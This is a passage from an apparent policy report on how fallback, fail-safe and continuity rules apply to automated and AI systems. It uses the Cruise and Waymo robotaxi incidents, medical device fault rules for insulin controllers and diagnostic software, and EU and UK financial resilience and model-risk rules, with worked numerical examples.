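The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had registered a collision but classified it as a side impact. Clearing the lane is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, and the car did so, stopping only when it detected an imbalance among its wheels. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

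The fallback manoeuvre worked as its designers intended, but it was wrongly triggered because it relied on the same software that had misjudged the collision, a common-cause failure. The check that ended the manoeuvre was crude and did not detect pedestrians, but it used a different kind of evidence.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars. According to the recall notice, the software could make a car try to pull over after a crash when it should stay in place. Later penalties, including $1.5 million under an agreement with NHTSA, were for omissions from Cruise's reports, not for the design of the manoeuvre.

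The EU regulation doesn't clearly rule out the same mistake. After an accident, the driving system must aim to stop the vehicle and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the safest possible place. A designer could read this as an instruction to clear the lane. The system must not resume normal operation until a check confirms that the vehicle is safe, but pulling over is arguably not normal operation.

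The early 2026 draft of the UN rules took the opposite approach, requiring the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group. The group objected that help takes a long time to arrive in many places. The objection has some merit on a fast road, where another vehicle could hit the stationary car. But there is a strong reason not to move the car if it can't detect whether somebody is underneath. A rule that let the car move only after confirming that nobody is underneath would suit both cases better than a fixed response.

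### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's software was designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. But a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its choice, and during the power failure Waymo received more of these requests than it could answer, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought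 them back to its depots in waves.

A remote support team can be overwhelmed when cars start asking for help more often. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If each car normally asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, about four workers are busy at any time, and a team of ten has ample spare capacity. If every car instead asks after each ten minutes of driving, the same team can answer only 1,200 requests an hour. Each car then gets an answer about every 50 minutes and spends 40 of them waiting, perhaps in a junction.

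These staffing figures are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. The power cut was a common cause that made the whole fleet need its backup at once. Axios reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which damaged the backup directly. Waiting for confirmation is cautious for a single car, but it can block an ambulance when hundreds of cars do it in a city whose traffic lights are out.

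Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. The company nevertheless changed its software to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. This differs from the remedy for Cruise, which was to make its cars stay put more often. According to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Waymo admitted that the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller.

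Regulators also reacted more mildly than they had to Cruise, which lost its permits within weeks. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, said it was looking into the stoppages. Two safety researchers, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, told Reuters that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This would address the problem of many cars stopping at once, which approval of a vehicle type can't, because the rules tolerate the nuisance of one car stopped at a junction.

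### How quickly a driver can take over

In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies that measured how long people took to intervene after a request or a critical event. The average of the mean times was about 2.7 seconds, below the ten seconds in Regulation 157, but the means ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer when they held a phone or tablet or were doing something that occupied their eyes. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they could hear or feel the warning, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment.

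Ten seconds may leave less margin than the 2.7-second average suggests, because most of the experiments took place in driving simulators with volunteers who knew that something was likely to happen. The practice effect suggests that a driver who hasn't had a takeover request for six months will respond more slowly. Response times also varied more in the conditions where the average was slower, so the slowest people fall further behind than the averages suggest.

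*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers in a simulator, facing no urgent hazard, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Some of them would have needed the automatic stop even though they were awake and willing to take over.

Takeover time also doesn't measure whether the person understands the traffic around them. It usually ends when they brake, steer or switch the system off, and someone can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing that a motorcycle is alongside.

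Regulators mostly check whether the person is present and alert. The draft UN rules required the system to assess whether the driver is "awake" and "correctly seated". The California DMV (2025) proposed defining a fallback-ready user as someone in the driver's seat who is able to operate the vehicle and receptive to a request to intervene. A camera can verify most of this but not the ability to drive, and the only evidence of that ability is a licence, which may have been issued 20 years earlier.

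### Whether the person can still do the work

A backup person who never does the work may get worse at it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known recent evidence. The researchers studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

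The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

If the software caused the fall, switching it off leaves patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought it, with adenomas found in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients. But the study was observational, and the centres also performed more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI, against 795 in the first), so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the software,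 which would be easier to reverse. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI throughout could separate these explanations.

Research on pilots suggests that mental skills fade faster than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. Their manual flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A person needs these mental skills to notice a silent failure, so practising only the physical part of the job would miss the larger weakness.

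Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't directly address whether those people could do the work themselves when the system is off. A bank could train its loan officers thoroughly in reading a credit model's scores and still have nobody who has assessed an application from scratch in two years.

### Information and staff

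A remote operator starts with less information than a driver. Regulation 2022/1426 requires cameras that show the inside and surroundings of the vehicle if a remote operator is part of the safety concept. But Kröger and Brettin point out that the stranded vehicle is usually the main source of the operator's data, and it may have stopped because its sensors failed. After a long period in which nothing happened, the operator also has to work out what went wrong, decide whether the cause is gone and perhaps calm the passengers. Kröger and Brettin think errors are likely, at least until operators gain experience.

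*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) discusses a German legal requirement that an autonomous car put itself in a state that minimises risk when it reaches the limits of its operating range. This probably means that the car must stop rather than continue with a remote operator's help. On this reading, the car must be able to stop on its own, and the operator resolves the situation afterwards. This seems safer, since a radio link can fail at the same moment as the car.

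The same conditions apply to a handover in an office, except that people have longer than ten seconds to respond. If the bank's credit model goes down, loan officers need the applicant's documents, which may be stored in the system that has just failed, and a way to assess them without the score. The bank also needs enough loan officers. Assessing 2,000 applications a day by hand, at 20 minutes each, takes about 670 hours, which requires more than 80 full-time staff. A bank that has kept ten can handle about an eighth of the applications, and it has to decide in its backup plan which ones come first.

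## Essential performance after a fault in medical devices

If a ventilator stops pushing air into the lungs of someone who can't breathe alone, that person may suffer brain damage within minutes. Medical law often treats the loss of a function as a hazard in itself, because a stopped device can leave a sick person without treatment. Stopping a factory machine, by contrast, usually leaves the people around it no worse off than before it was switched on.

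### The fault rules in the Medical Device Regulation

The main EU rules on faults are in Annex I of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Section 17.1 requires manufacturers to design software and devices with programmable electronics to perform reliably and in line with their intended use. Manufacturers must also plan for a *single fault condition*, in which one protective means has failed or one abnormal condition is present. They must adopt appropriate means to eliminate or reduce as far as possible "consequent risks or impairment of performance".

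Section 17.1 covers performance as well as risk, so manufacturers must also address the treatment a patient loses when a device fails. Section 18.1, which covers powered devices other than implants, mentions only consequent risks. So did the directive that the MDR replaced, even for programmable systems. An engineer who read only section 18.1 could conclude that a device need only shut down without hurting anyone.

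Section 2 of the Annex largely prevents a manufacturer from using the "or" to argue that it may ignore performance once it has dealt with the risk. Under that section, reducing risks "as far as possible" means reducing them without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. Switching off a ventilator removes the danger of excessive air pressure but also the whole benefit of the device.

Section 21.2 requires devices that supply energy or substances to prevent or indicate any dangerous inadequacy in the amount delivered, and to prevent, as far as possible, the accidental release of dangerous levels. An insulin pump, for example, must guard against delivering too little insulin as well as too much.

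Section 18 requires devices to warn of power problems but doesn't require a backup battery. If a patient's safety depends on a battery, the device must monitor it and warn when its capacity becomes critical. If safety depends on the mains, the device needs an alarm for power failures. An alarm does little for someone using a ventilator at home while their carer is out, so the manufacturer would have to consider a backup battery under section 17.1 and its general duty to control risks.

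### Essential performance in IEC 60601-1

IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, sets more detailed requirements. It distinguishes *basic safety*, which is protection from direct physical hazards such as electric shock, from *essential performance*. Essential performance is the performance of a clinical function whose loss, or degradation beyond the manufacturer's limits, would create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer must identify these functions and set limits for them, both in normal use and in a single fault condition.

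This gives designers a principled way to plan reduced operation. A ventilator's airflow is essential, but sending data to the hospital's records probably isn't. If a fault leaves too little computing power for both, the ventilator can stop sending data.

Unlike a ventilator, an X-ray source should cut its beam if the timer that ends an exposure fails while the beam is on. Continuing would add radiation without any benefit, and the patient can come back for another picture. The manufacturers of both devices apply the same rule, which is to consider what would harm the patient after the fault, but they reach different results because the harms differ.

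The right response to a fault can depend on the procedure, even for the same machine. A cardiologist threading a wire through an artery follows it on live X-ray, and losing the picture halfway could injure the patient. The designer might prefer a lower dose and a coarser picture to a blank screen, at least for some faults.

A medical device can sometimes fail and still meet its essential performance requirement by sounding an alarm. ISO 80601-2-12, the standard for critical care ventilators, describes essential performance as delivering ventilation within the alarm limits or generating an alarm. This is reasonable in an intensive care unit, where a nurse who hears the alarm can take over ventilation within seconds by squeezing a resuscitation bag.

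The idea of a single fault fits software less well. MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, points out that single faults can occur anywhere in a control circuit, including its software. But a single-fault analysis assumes that the other protections still work, and an error in code shared by the dosing function and its safety check can make both fail (a common-cause failure).

### How an insulin controller gives up control

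The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written unusually specific rules for insulin controllers like the one in the earlier examples, whether or not they use machine learning. FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022) sets out these "special controls", which are requirements for one type of device. The agency created this device category in 2019 for a controller from Tandem Diabetes Care. Manufacturers of later controllers can use a simpler approval route if they show that their product is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, but they must meet the same special controls.

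The order lists inappropriate drug delivery as a risk and, separately, failure to provide treatment when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump. The manufacturer must document measures that ensure "safe therapy is maintained" when communication breaks down and when it returns. The order leaves the manufacturer to propose what safe therapy is and the FDA to judge whether the measures are appropriate.

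IEC 60601-1-10, a companion to the general standard, covers equipment that measures a patient's condition and adjusts the treatment automatically. It uses the term *fallback mode* for the condition that such equipment enters when it can no longer do this. A clearance summary for the Omnipod 5, an insulin pump made by Insulet, describes one. According to a copy published by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, the system responds to a lost sensor signal as follows:

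1. If the controller has received no sensor data for 20 minutes, it switches from full automation to a limited mode.
2. In that mode, the wearer receives no more than the preprogrammed *basal* rate, the steady background dose that a pump delivers between meals.
3. When the sensor sends a valid glucose value, full automation resumes.

A controller should also alert the wearer, who can then test their blood with a finger prick and replace the sensor. But the switch to the limited mode doesn't depend on anyone responding to the alert, so it works even while the wearer is asleep.

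A hypothetical example shows why a 20-minute delay can be acceptable. Suppose the preset rate is 0.8 units of insulin an hour, and a controller has doubled it after a meal when the sensor drops out. If the controller holds the doubled rate for 20 minutes, the wearer gets about 0.27 units more than at the preset rate. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin would lower glucose by about 13 mg/dL, which would rarely matter. Over an eight-hour night, the doubled rate would deliver 6.4 extra units, enough in principle to lower glucose by 320 mg/dL, which few people could survive without treatment.

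The preset rate avoids both this overdose and the slower danger of stopping altogether. The limited mode uses it as a maximum, which makes sense because the overdose is the more urgent danger.

The preset rate used in this fallback can go out of date. Someone whose controller has worked well for a year may have gained weight or started a new medicine. Because the controller adjusts for these changes, nobody has a reason to update the preset rate. The backup gets worse unnoticed while the main system works, much as doctors may lose skill when software does part of their work.

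A controller may also have to switch to its fallback while the sensor is working. Suppose it has delivered its maximum dose for several hours and the wearer's glucose is still rising. The most likely cause may be a blocked tube that keeps insulin from reaching the body. Returning to the preset rate wouldn't help, because that insulin has to pass through the same tube. The useful part of the fallback is then the alert, which lets the wearer find the blockage.

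### Reconnecting, suspending and raising the alarm

The FDA's rules also cover what happens when a lost connection comes back. Suppose the controller sends a command for two units of insulin and the link fails before the pump confirms the dose. If the controller treats the dose as undelivered and repeats the command, the wearer may get four units. If it treats the dose as delivered, the wearer may get none. The manufacturer must therefore test how the system handles commands and malfunctions during an interruption. The controller must also log its commands, the pump's confirmations, alarms and any loss of contact. These logs also help investigators identify the device at fault, since different companies may have made the sensor, controller and pump.

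For some controllers, stopping is the intended treatment. FDA's *Product Classification* describes an "insulin suspend" type, which temporarily halts the pump at specified glucose thresholds and then resumes delivery. A low glucose reading means more insulin would do harm, so stopping is the right response for a while, but the controller has to restart the pump before the pause becomes dangerous.

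Alarms can depend on another device. Medtronic's software for predicting low glucose has no user interface, and its alarms reach the wearer through the pump or a phone app, according to FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026). A manufacturer that relies on the app has to plan for a flat phone battery. According to clearance documents on Innolitics, another controller is not recommended for anyone who cannot notice alerts or alarms. It is right to disclose this limit, but it excludes some people who would find it hard to manage their insulin by hand and might benefit most from automation.

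The special controls also require manufacturers to document how their protective measures affect essential performance. A low ceiling on each insulin dose prevents more overdoses but leaves someone who has eaten a large meal with too little insulin. The manufacturer has to justify the ceiling it chooses, and can't present every additional restriction as an improvement in safety.

A simpler fallback mode also eases the problem with the AI Act's stop button, which has to bring a system to a halt in a safe state. The FDA's (2025) clearance letter for the Omnipod 5 algorithm describes a manual mode in which the pump still works with the algorithm off. The manufacturer of an AI controller built this way could argue that the stop button has to halt only the algorithm. The pump would then return to its preset rate.

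### When the sensor is wrong

The limited mode responds to missing data, but a sensor can also send wrong data. If the sensor reports 180 mg/dL when the true value is 90, the controller may give a dose that the wearer doesn't need. The special controls require the controller to keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds, but 180 is well within them.

The FDA addresses faulty glucose readings partly by restricting which sensors a controller can use. A controller may normally take readings only from a type of glucose monitor that the agency has cleared for this use, and the manufacturer must specify how well the sensor has to perform. These requirements make large errors rarer but don't help the system detect them. For that, it needs a second source of evidence, such as a finger-prick test or a check for readings that change faster than glucose plausibly could.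 The rate check would miss a sensor that drifted slowly.

### Diagnostic software

Software that helps diagnose disease has a much easier fallback, because a clinician can usually read the scan without it. If a program that checks brain scans for bleeding crashes, the radiologist goes back to the ordinary worklist. Patients may wait longer, but the hospital still provides the service, as long as its staff have kept the skill to read scans unaided.

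An unnoticed error can be worse than a crash. Suppose 20 scans are waiting for a radiologist who needs six minutes for each. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, a scan waits 57 minutes on average. If a triage program moves four suspicious scans to the front, those four wait nine minutes on average and the other 16 wait 69. A patient whose bleed the program missed is therefore likely to wait about 12 minutes longer than if the program had been switched off.

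That alone is a poor reason to switch the program off. If it catches nine bleeds in ten, the average patient with a bleed waits 15 minutes instead of 57. The greater danger is that the radiologist trusts the program and looks less carefully at scans it hasn't flagged. A patient whose bleed the program missed may then go undiagnosed, with no alarm to alert staff to the error.

Section 17.1's rule on single faults probably doesn't cover such a miss, because nothing has broken, no protective means has failed, and a bleed with an unusual shape is hardly an abnormal condition of the device. The manufacturer must still meet the general performance requirements. Section 15.1 of the MDR also requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose, and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. These requirements apply during the software's normal operation, when most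 of a model's mistakes occur.

The MDR is more explicit about devices for lay people, which must, where appropriate, include a procedure that warns the user if the device has failed to provide a valid result. A skin-cancer app could comply by rejecting blurred photographs. But if the app misclassifies a sharp photograph, nothing indicates to it that the result is invalid.

Some diagnostic software is used where no specialist is present. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease in ordinary doctors' practices. If it can't produce a result, the practice has to refer the patient to an eye specialist, and the wait could be long. A manufacturer of such software can't assume that a clinician will take over immediately.

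### The FDA's guidance on AI and planned changes

Retraining a model may correct some of these errors, but it can also introduce new ones. The FDA has therefore developed a procedure, called a *predetermined change control plan*, for changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. The US Congress authorised these plans in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

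A plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on benefit and risk. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. For example, the maker of the brain-scan program could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and specify the accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version falls short, the manufacturer shouldn't release it, and hospitals keep using the old one.

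But manufacturers often retrain a model because the old version has drifted. A sensible plan would cover the case where retraining fails and the existing model's accuracy has also become unacceptable. The manufacturer could, for example, restrict the software to scanners on which it still works or withdraw it.

In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance on the whole life of AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers describe their data and model, test performance in relevant groups of patients, tell users about known limitations and explain how they will monitor the device after sale. Monitoring is the most relevant to fallbacks because a hospital can use the results to decide when to return to ordinary reading. Unlike the special controls, this kind of FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, even when final.

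### How the MDR and the AI Act fit together

In the EU, an AI device may have to comply with both the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act. In June 2025, two groups of national representatives, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the AI Board, jointly published answers to common questions in *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)* (MDCG 2025-6). The document isn't legally binding, and the two groups intend to keep updating it.

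OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary for manufacturers, explains that most AI devices that need a notified body count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act doesn't change a device's class under the MDR. Manufacturers can use a single quality system, set of technical documents and conformity assessment for both laws, as long as they fully cover the requirements of each.

Much of the evidence for the insulin controller should be useful under both laws. Tests of what happens when the sensor signal disappears are relevant to section 17.1 of the MDR and to the resilience requirement in Article 15(4) of the AI Act. But the two laws don't overlap completely, because the AI Act's data quality rules also cover whether the controller doses less accurately for a group of patients who were rare in its training data, which a test of the fallback doesn't measure.

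Al-Faruque (2025), in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*, reports that the guidance also covers predetermined changes. The AI Act has a rule similar to the American plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment.

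### Limiting the AI Act's duties for medical devices

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow the Commission to reduce this double regulation. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, it can limit AI Act duties where the product law ensures an equivalent or higher level of protection for health, safety or fundamental rights. The limits must not lower the AI Act's overall protection. They also don't apply automatically, so a manufacturer can't decide for itself that the MDR is sufficient. The Commission has to specify the systems, the duties and the extent of each limit in delegated acts by 2 August 2027.

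The AI Act's duty of robustness after a fault looks like a strong candidate for exemption in the case of insulin controllers. The MDR's duty on single faults is binding, covers lost performance as well as danger, and is supported by detailed standards. The AI Act's sentence on backup and fail-safe plans adds little to that. The case is weaker for diagnostic software, whose most serious errors, such as a missed bleed, mostly occur without a fault. If the Commission exempted all medical devices from the robustness duty because of the MDR's fault rules, it would be relying on rules that hardly address such errors.

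### The proposed revision of the MDR

In December 2025 the Commission proposed broader changes to simplify the device rules, which may replace this mechanism. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation had found the current framework caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, lists relaxed classification rules for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification among the main changes.

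Under the AI Act, a medical device is high-risk only if it needs a third-party assessment. Software that moved into the lowest MDR class would generally no longer need assessment by a notified body, so it would also lose its high-risk status, and nobody outside the company would check its fallback before sale.

The proposal by the European Commission (2025) would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws, as the 2026 amendments did with machinery. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned against removing devices from the AI Act in this way. Some of its members earn money from assessing devices, which is a reason for some caution. But the concern is fair for diagnostic software, where the AI Act adds the most.

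The revision isn't law yet. The Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026. The Parliament and the Council of national ministers then have to agree on a text. If they accept the move to Section B, the Commission's power to limit particular duties will no longer apply to medical devices, because it covers only the laws in Section A. Until they decide, the maker of an insulin controller has to prepare for the AI Act's August 2028 requirements without knowing whether those requirements will apply.

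## Continuity of service in financial law, and its exceptions

A bank has to plan for the failure of a service, such as transferring money between accounts, rather than the failure of a device, as a ventilator maker does. Financial law leaves the bank largely free to choose the technology. If the payment software stops, the bank may switch to a second data centre, an older program or manual processing by clerks, as long as customers' money arrives in time.

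The bank can't pass this duty of operational resilience on to a supplier. If it buys fraud detection from another company and that company's servers fail, the bank is still responsible to its supervisor.

### What DORA requires

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, payment companies and trading venues. Its strictest duties concern *critical or important functions*. A function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, soundness or continuity of service. It also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its legal obligations. Payments would qualify at almost any bank. Credit scoring would probably qualify at an online lender, but perhaps not at a bank that makes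 only a few large loans.

DORA requires firms to analyse how a severe disruption would affect them and to design their systems accordingly, in particular by "adequately ensuring the redundancy of all critical components". It thus makes redundancy a duty, which the AI Act does not. All but the smallest firms must also keep spare computing capacity, and every firm must have backup systems and procedures for restoring data.

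For each function, a firm sets two objectives. The *recovery time objective* is the longest that the function should be unavailable after a disruption. The *recovery point objective* is the most data that the firm can accept losing, expressed as a period of time. For example, a bank might set a recovery time objective of two hours and a recovery point objective of 15 minutes for its payment system. If the system crashes at 2 p.m., the bank should have it running again by 4 p.m., with all records from before 1.45 p.m. intact.

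Firms can easily underestimate the second objective for a machine-learning system. The model may change only every few months, so a week-old copy is good enough. But a fraud model also needs recent data, such as how much a customer has sent to new payees in the past hour. If the bank restores the model with yesterday's data, the model will be running again on time but will score transactions badly. DORA requires firms to check and reconcile their data after a recovery, which should reveal this mistake if the checks include the model's inputs.

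Banks choose their own recovery objectives, but the European Union's technical standards under DORA set recovery limits for firms that whole markets depend on. Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, must be able to recover critical functions within two hours. The same limit applies to central securities depositories, which record who owns which securities. Trading venues must be able to resume trading within about two hours and lose almost no data.

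Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and for all but the smallest, the tests must include switching to the backup. The technical standards require tests that challenge the plan's assumptions and verify that critical functions can run appropriately on the backup "for a sufficient period of time". This wording matters for AI because a test that only checks whether a spare fraud model starts would not reveal that nobody has retrained it for two years. Firms selected by supervisors must also undergo a harder test, normally at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems.

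DORA also requires an exit strategy for each technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move to them without disrupting its business or reducing the quality of its service. The strategy must cover a decline in the supplier's quality as well as a failure. Switching suppliers is harder for a model than for ordinary data storage. A bank that leaves its fraud-detection supplier can take its payment records, but usually not the model. It then has to set new thresholds for the replacement model, because a score of 0.8 from one model may indicate a much higher risk than 0.8 from another.

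DORA requires firms to be able to stop part of their operations so that the rest can keep running. A firm must design its network so that it can instantly sever or segment connections to prevent a problem from spreading, and its plans must include measures to contain each type of incident.

### Impact tolerances in the United Kingdom

The UK's rules start from the harm an interruption does to people outside the firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, require firms to identify their *important business services*. These are services to outside users whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the firm's soundness or the financial system. For each service, the firm then sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it may accept. Since 31 March 2025,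 firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions.

An impact tolerance marks the point at which harm to customers or markets becomes intolerable. It differs from a recovery time objective, which is a target for getting a function running again, although both are usually set in hours. A bank with a four-hour tolerance for payments might give its payment software a two-hour objective, which leaves two hours to clear the backlog. DORA also uses the term, but only requires firms to analyse their "impact tolerance for ICT disruptions" as part of their strategy.

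FCA guidance includes an exception that matters for faulty software. A firm should generally not restore a service within its tolerance if doing so would breach another regulatory obligation or increase the risk of harm to its clients or the financial system. If a bank can only resume payments by using a program that sends money to the wrong accounts, it should miss its four-hour tolerance. UK firms must therefore be able to continue a service, but they still have to judge whether they should.

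### A payment service without its fraud model

Suppose a bank handles 60,000 payments an hour, ten hours a day, and one in 2,000 is fraudulent. A machine-learning model checks each payment and stops 24 of the 30 frauds in an average hour. The bank has set an impact tolerance of four hours for its payment service. The model crashes one morning.

The bank could hold every payment until the model is back. No fraud would get through, but the service would be down and the four hours would start to run. If the bank instead released every payment unchecked, the service would continue, but an additional 24 frauds would get through each hour, or 96 in four hours.

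A better backup would be a few fixed rules. Suppose the bank holds only large payments to new payees, which make up 3% of the total and include half of the frauds. The bank would let through nine more frauds an hour than the model did, or 36 in four hours, but 97% of payments would arrive on time.

However, staff now have 1,800 held payments to review every hour. Twenty people who take three minutes per payment can review 400, so the queue grows by 1,400 an hour. A customer whose payment joins it 70 minutes into the outage will wait more than four hours, unless the model comes back in time to clear the queue. Whether the bank has stayed within its tolerance depends on what it measures. Most customers notice nothing, but the held payments are the large ones, and somebody may lose a house because the deposit didn't arrive. Firms can add other measures to the time limit, such as the number or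 value of delayed payments, and a bank with this backup has good reason to.

The four-hour tolerance applies to the payment service, not the fraud model. The model could be down for two days without a breach if the fixed rules worked well and the bank had enough reviewers. A resilience plan that listed only a recovery time for the model would leave out the cheaper solution of hiring or training more staff.

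The AI Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the Act's robustness requirement doesn't apply to this model. The bank's duty to have a backup comes from financial law.

### When the model runs on time and is wrong

Now suppose the fraud model keeps running, but a data supplier changes the format of one field and the model starts to rate every payment as safe. The payment service runs normally. If nobody notices for ten working days, 2,400 additional frauds get through, 25 times as many as in a four-hour model outage with no fraud checks.

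The bank has breached no recovery objective, because nothing has been out of service. A time-based impact tolerance would not register the failure either.

DORA's wording covers more than downtime. It defines digital operational resilience to include the "continued provision of financial services and their quality", and a function can count as critical because of the harm its "defective" performance would cause. The technical standards require recovery plans to account for scenarios in which the quality of a critical function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". A bank that followed this wording closely would have a plan for a fraud model that has stopped detecting fraud. But DORA doesn't specify how to measure quality or how quickly a firm must detect a decline.

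The duty to protect the *integrity* of data helps with some silent failures. In information security, data has integrity if nothing has corrupted it or altered it without authority. The changed field arguably violates this requirement, and a routine check on incoming files could detect it within minutes. Drift doesn't violate it, because when fraudsters invent a new trick, the model reaches the wrong conclusion from records that are complete and correct.

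Drift may not count as an incident under DORA. An ICT-related incident is an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. A model that gets slightly worse each week fits this definition poorly. Under the technical standards, firms should still consider harm to their transactions and operations when deciding whether to trigger their incident response, so a sudden wave of fraud should get attention, but a slow increase might not.

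### What model risk rules add

Banks have a separate tradition of checking whether their models are right. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out how the larger UK banks that use their own models to calculate capital should manage *model risk*. It covers all their models, including AI. The PRA expects someone independent of the developers to validate each model, and the bank to monitor its performance. If validation or monitoring reveals serious deficiencies, the bank should consider restricting the model's use, and may have to prohibit some uses. This is the closest that financial rules come to a fail-safe plan for a model that is still running but producing wrong results.

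The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) jointly with two other US bank regulators. It replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that was the best-known text in this field. The new guidance describes *outcomes analysis*, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the results persistently fall outside the bank's thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

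The Federal Reserve also discusses aggregate risk, which includes the risk of several models failing from the same cause. If a bank's fraud and money-laundering models rely on the same customer records, an error in those records can cause both to fail.

Two details of the American guidance affect backup plans. First, it allows that a bank may need to use a model before validating it when a business need is urgent, and recommends limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A spare model that a bank rushes into service during an outage would fit this description. Second, its definition of a model excludes deterministic, rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The fixed rules that replace the fraud model may therefore fall outside the guidance, even though they protect every customer while the model is down. Somebody should still test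 them, since a rule that holds payments over £1,000 becomes less useful as fraudsters learn to keep payments just below that limit.

The revised guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including those two kinds.

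Model risk guidance thus fills much of the gap. It covers how a bank can find out that a model is wrong, but not how long the bank may keep using the model after that, or what should replace it. DORA requires a tested substitute and a time limit, but a crash normally triggers the switch. A bank could combine the two by setting a maximum time for detecting a bad model as well as for replacing it. For fraud, a detection limit of a few days may be realistic, because victims complain. For loans, the bank would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden change in the share of applicants it accepts.

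### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

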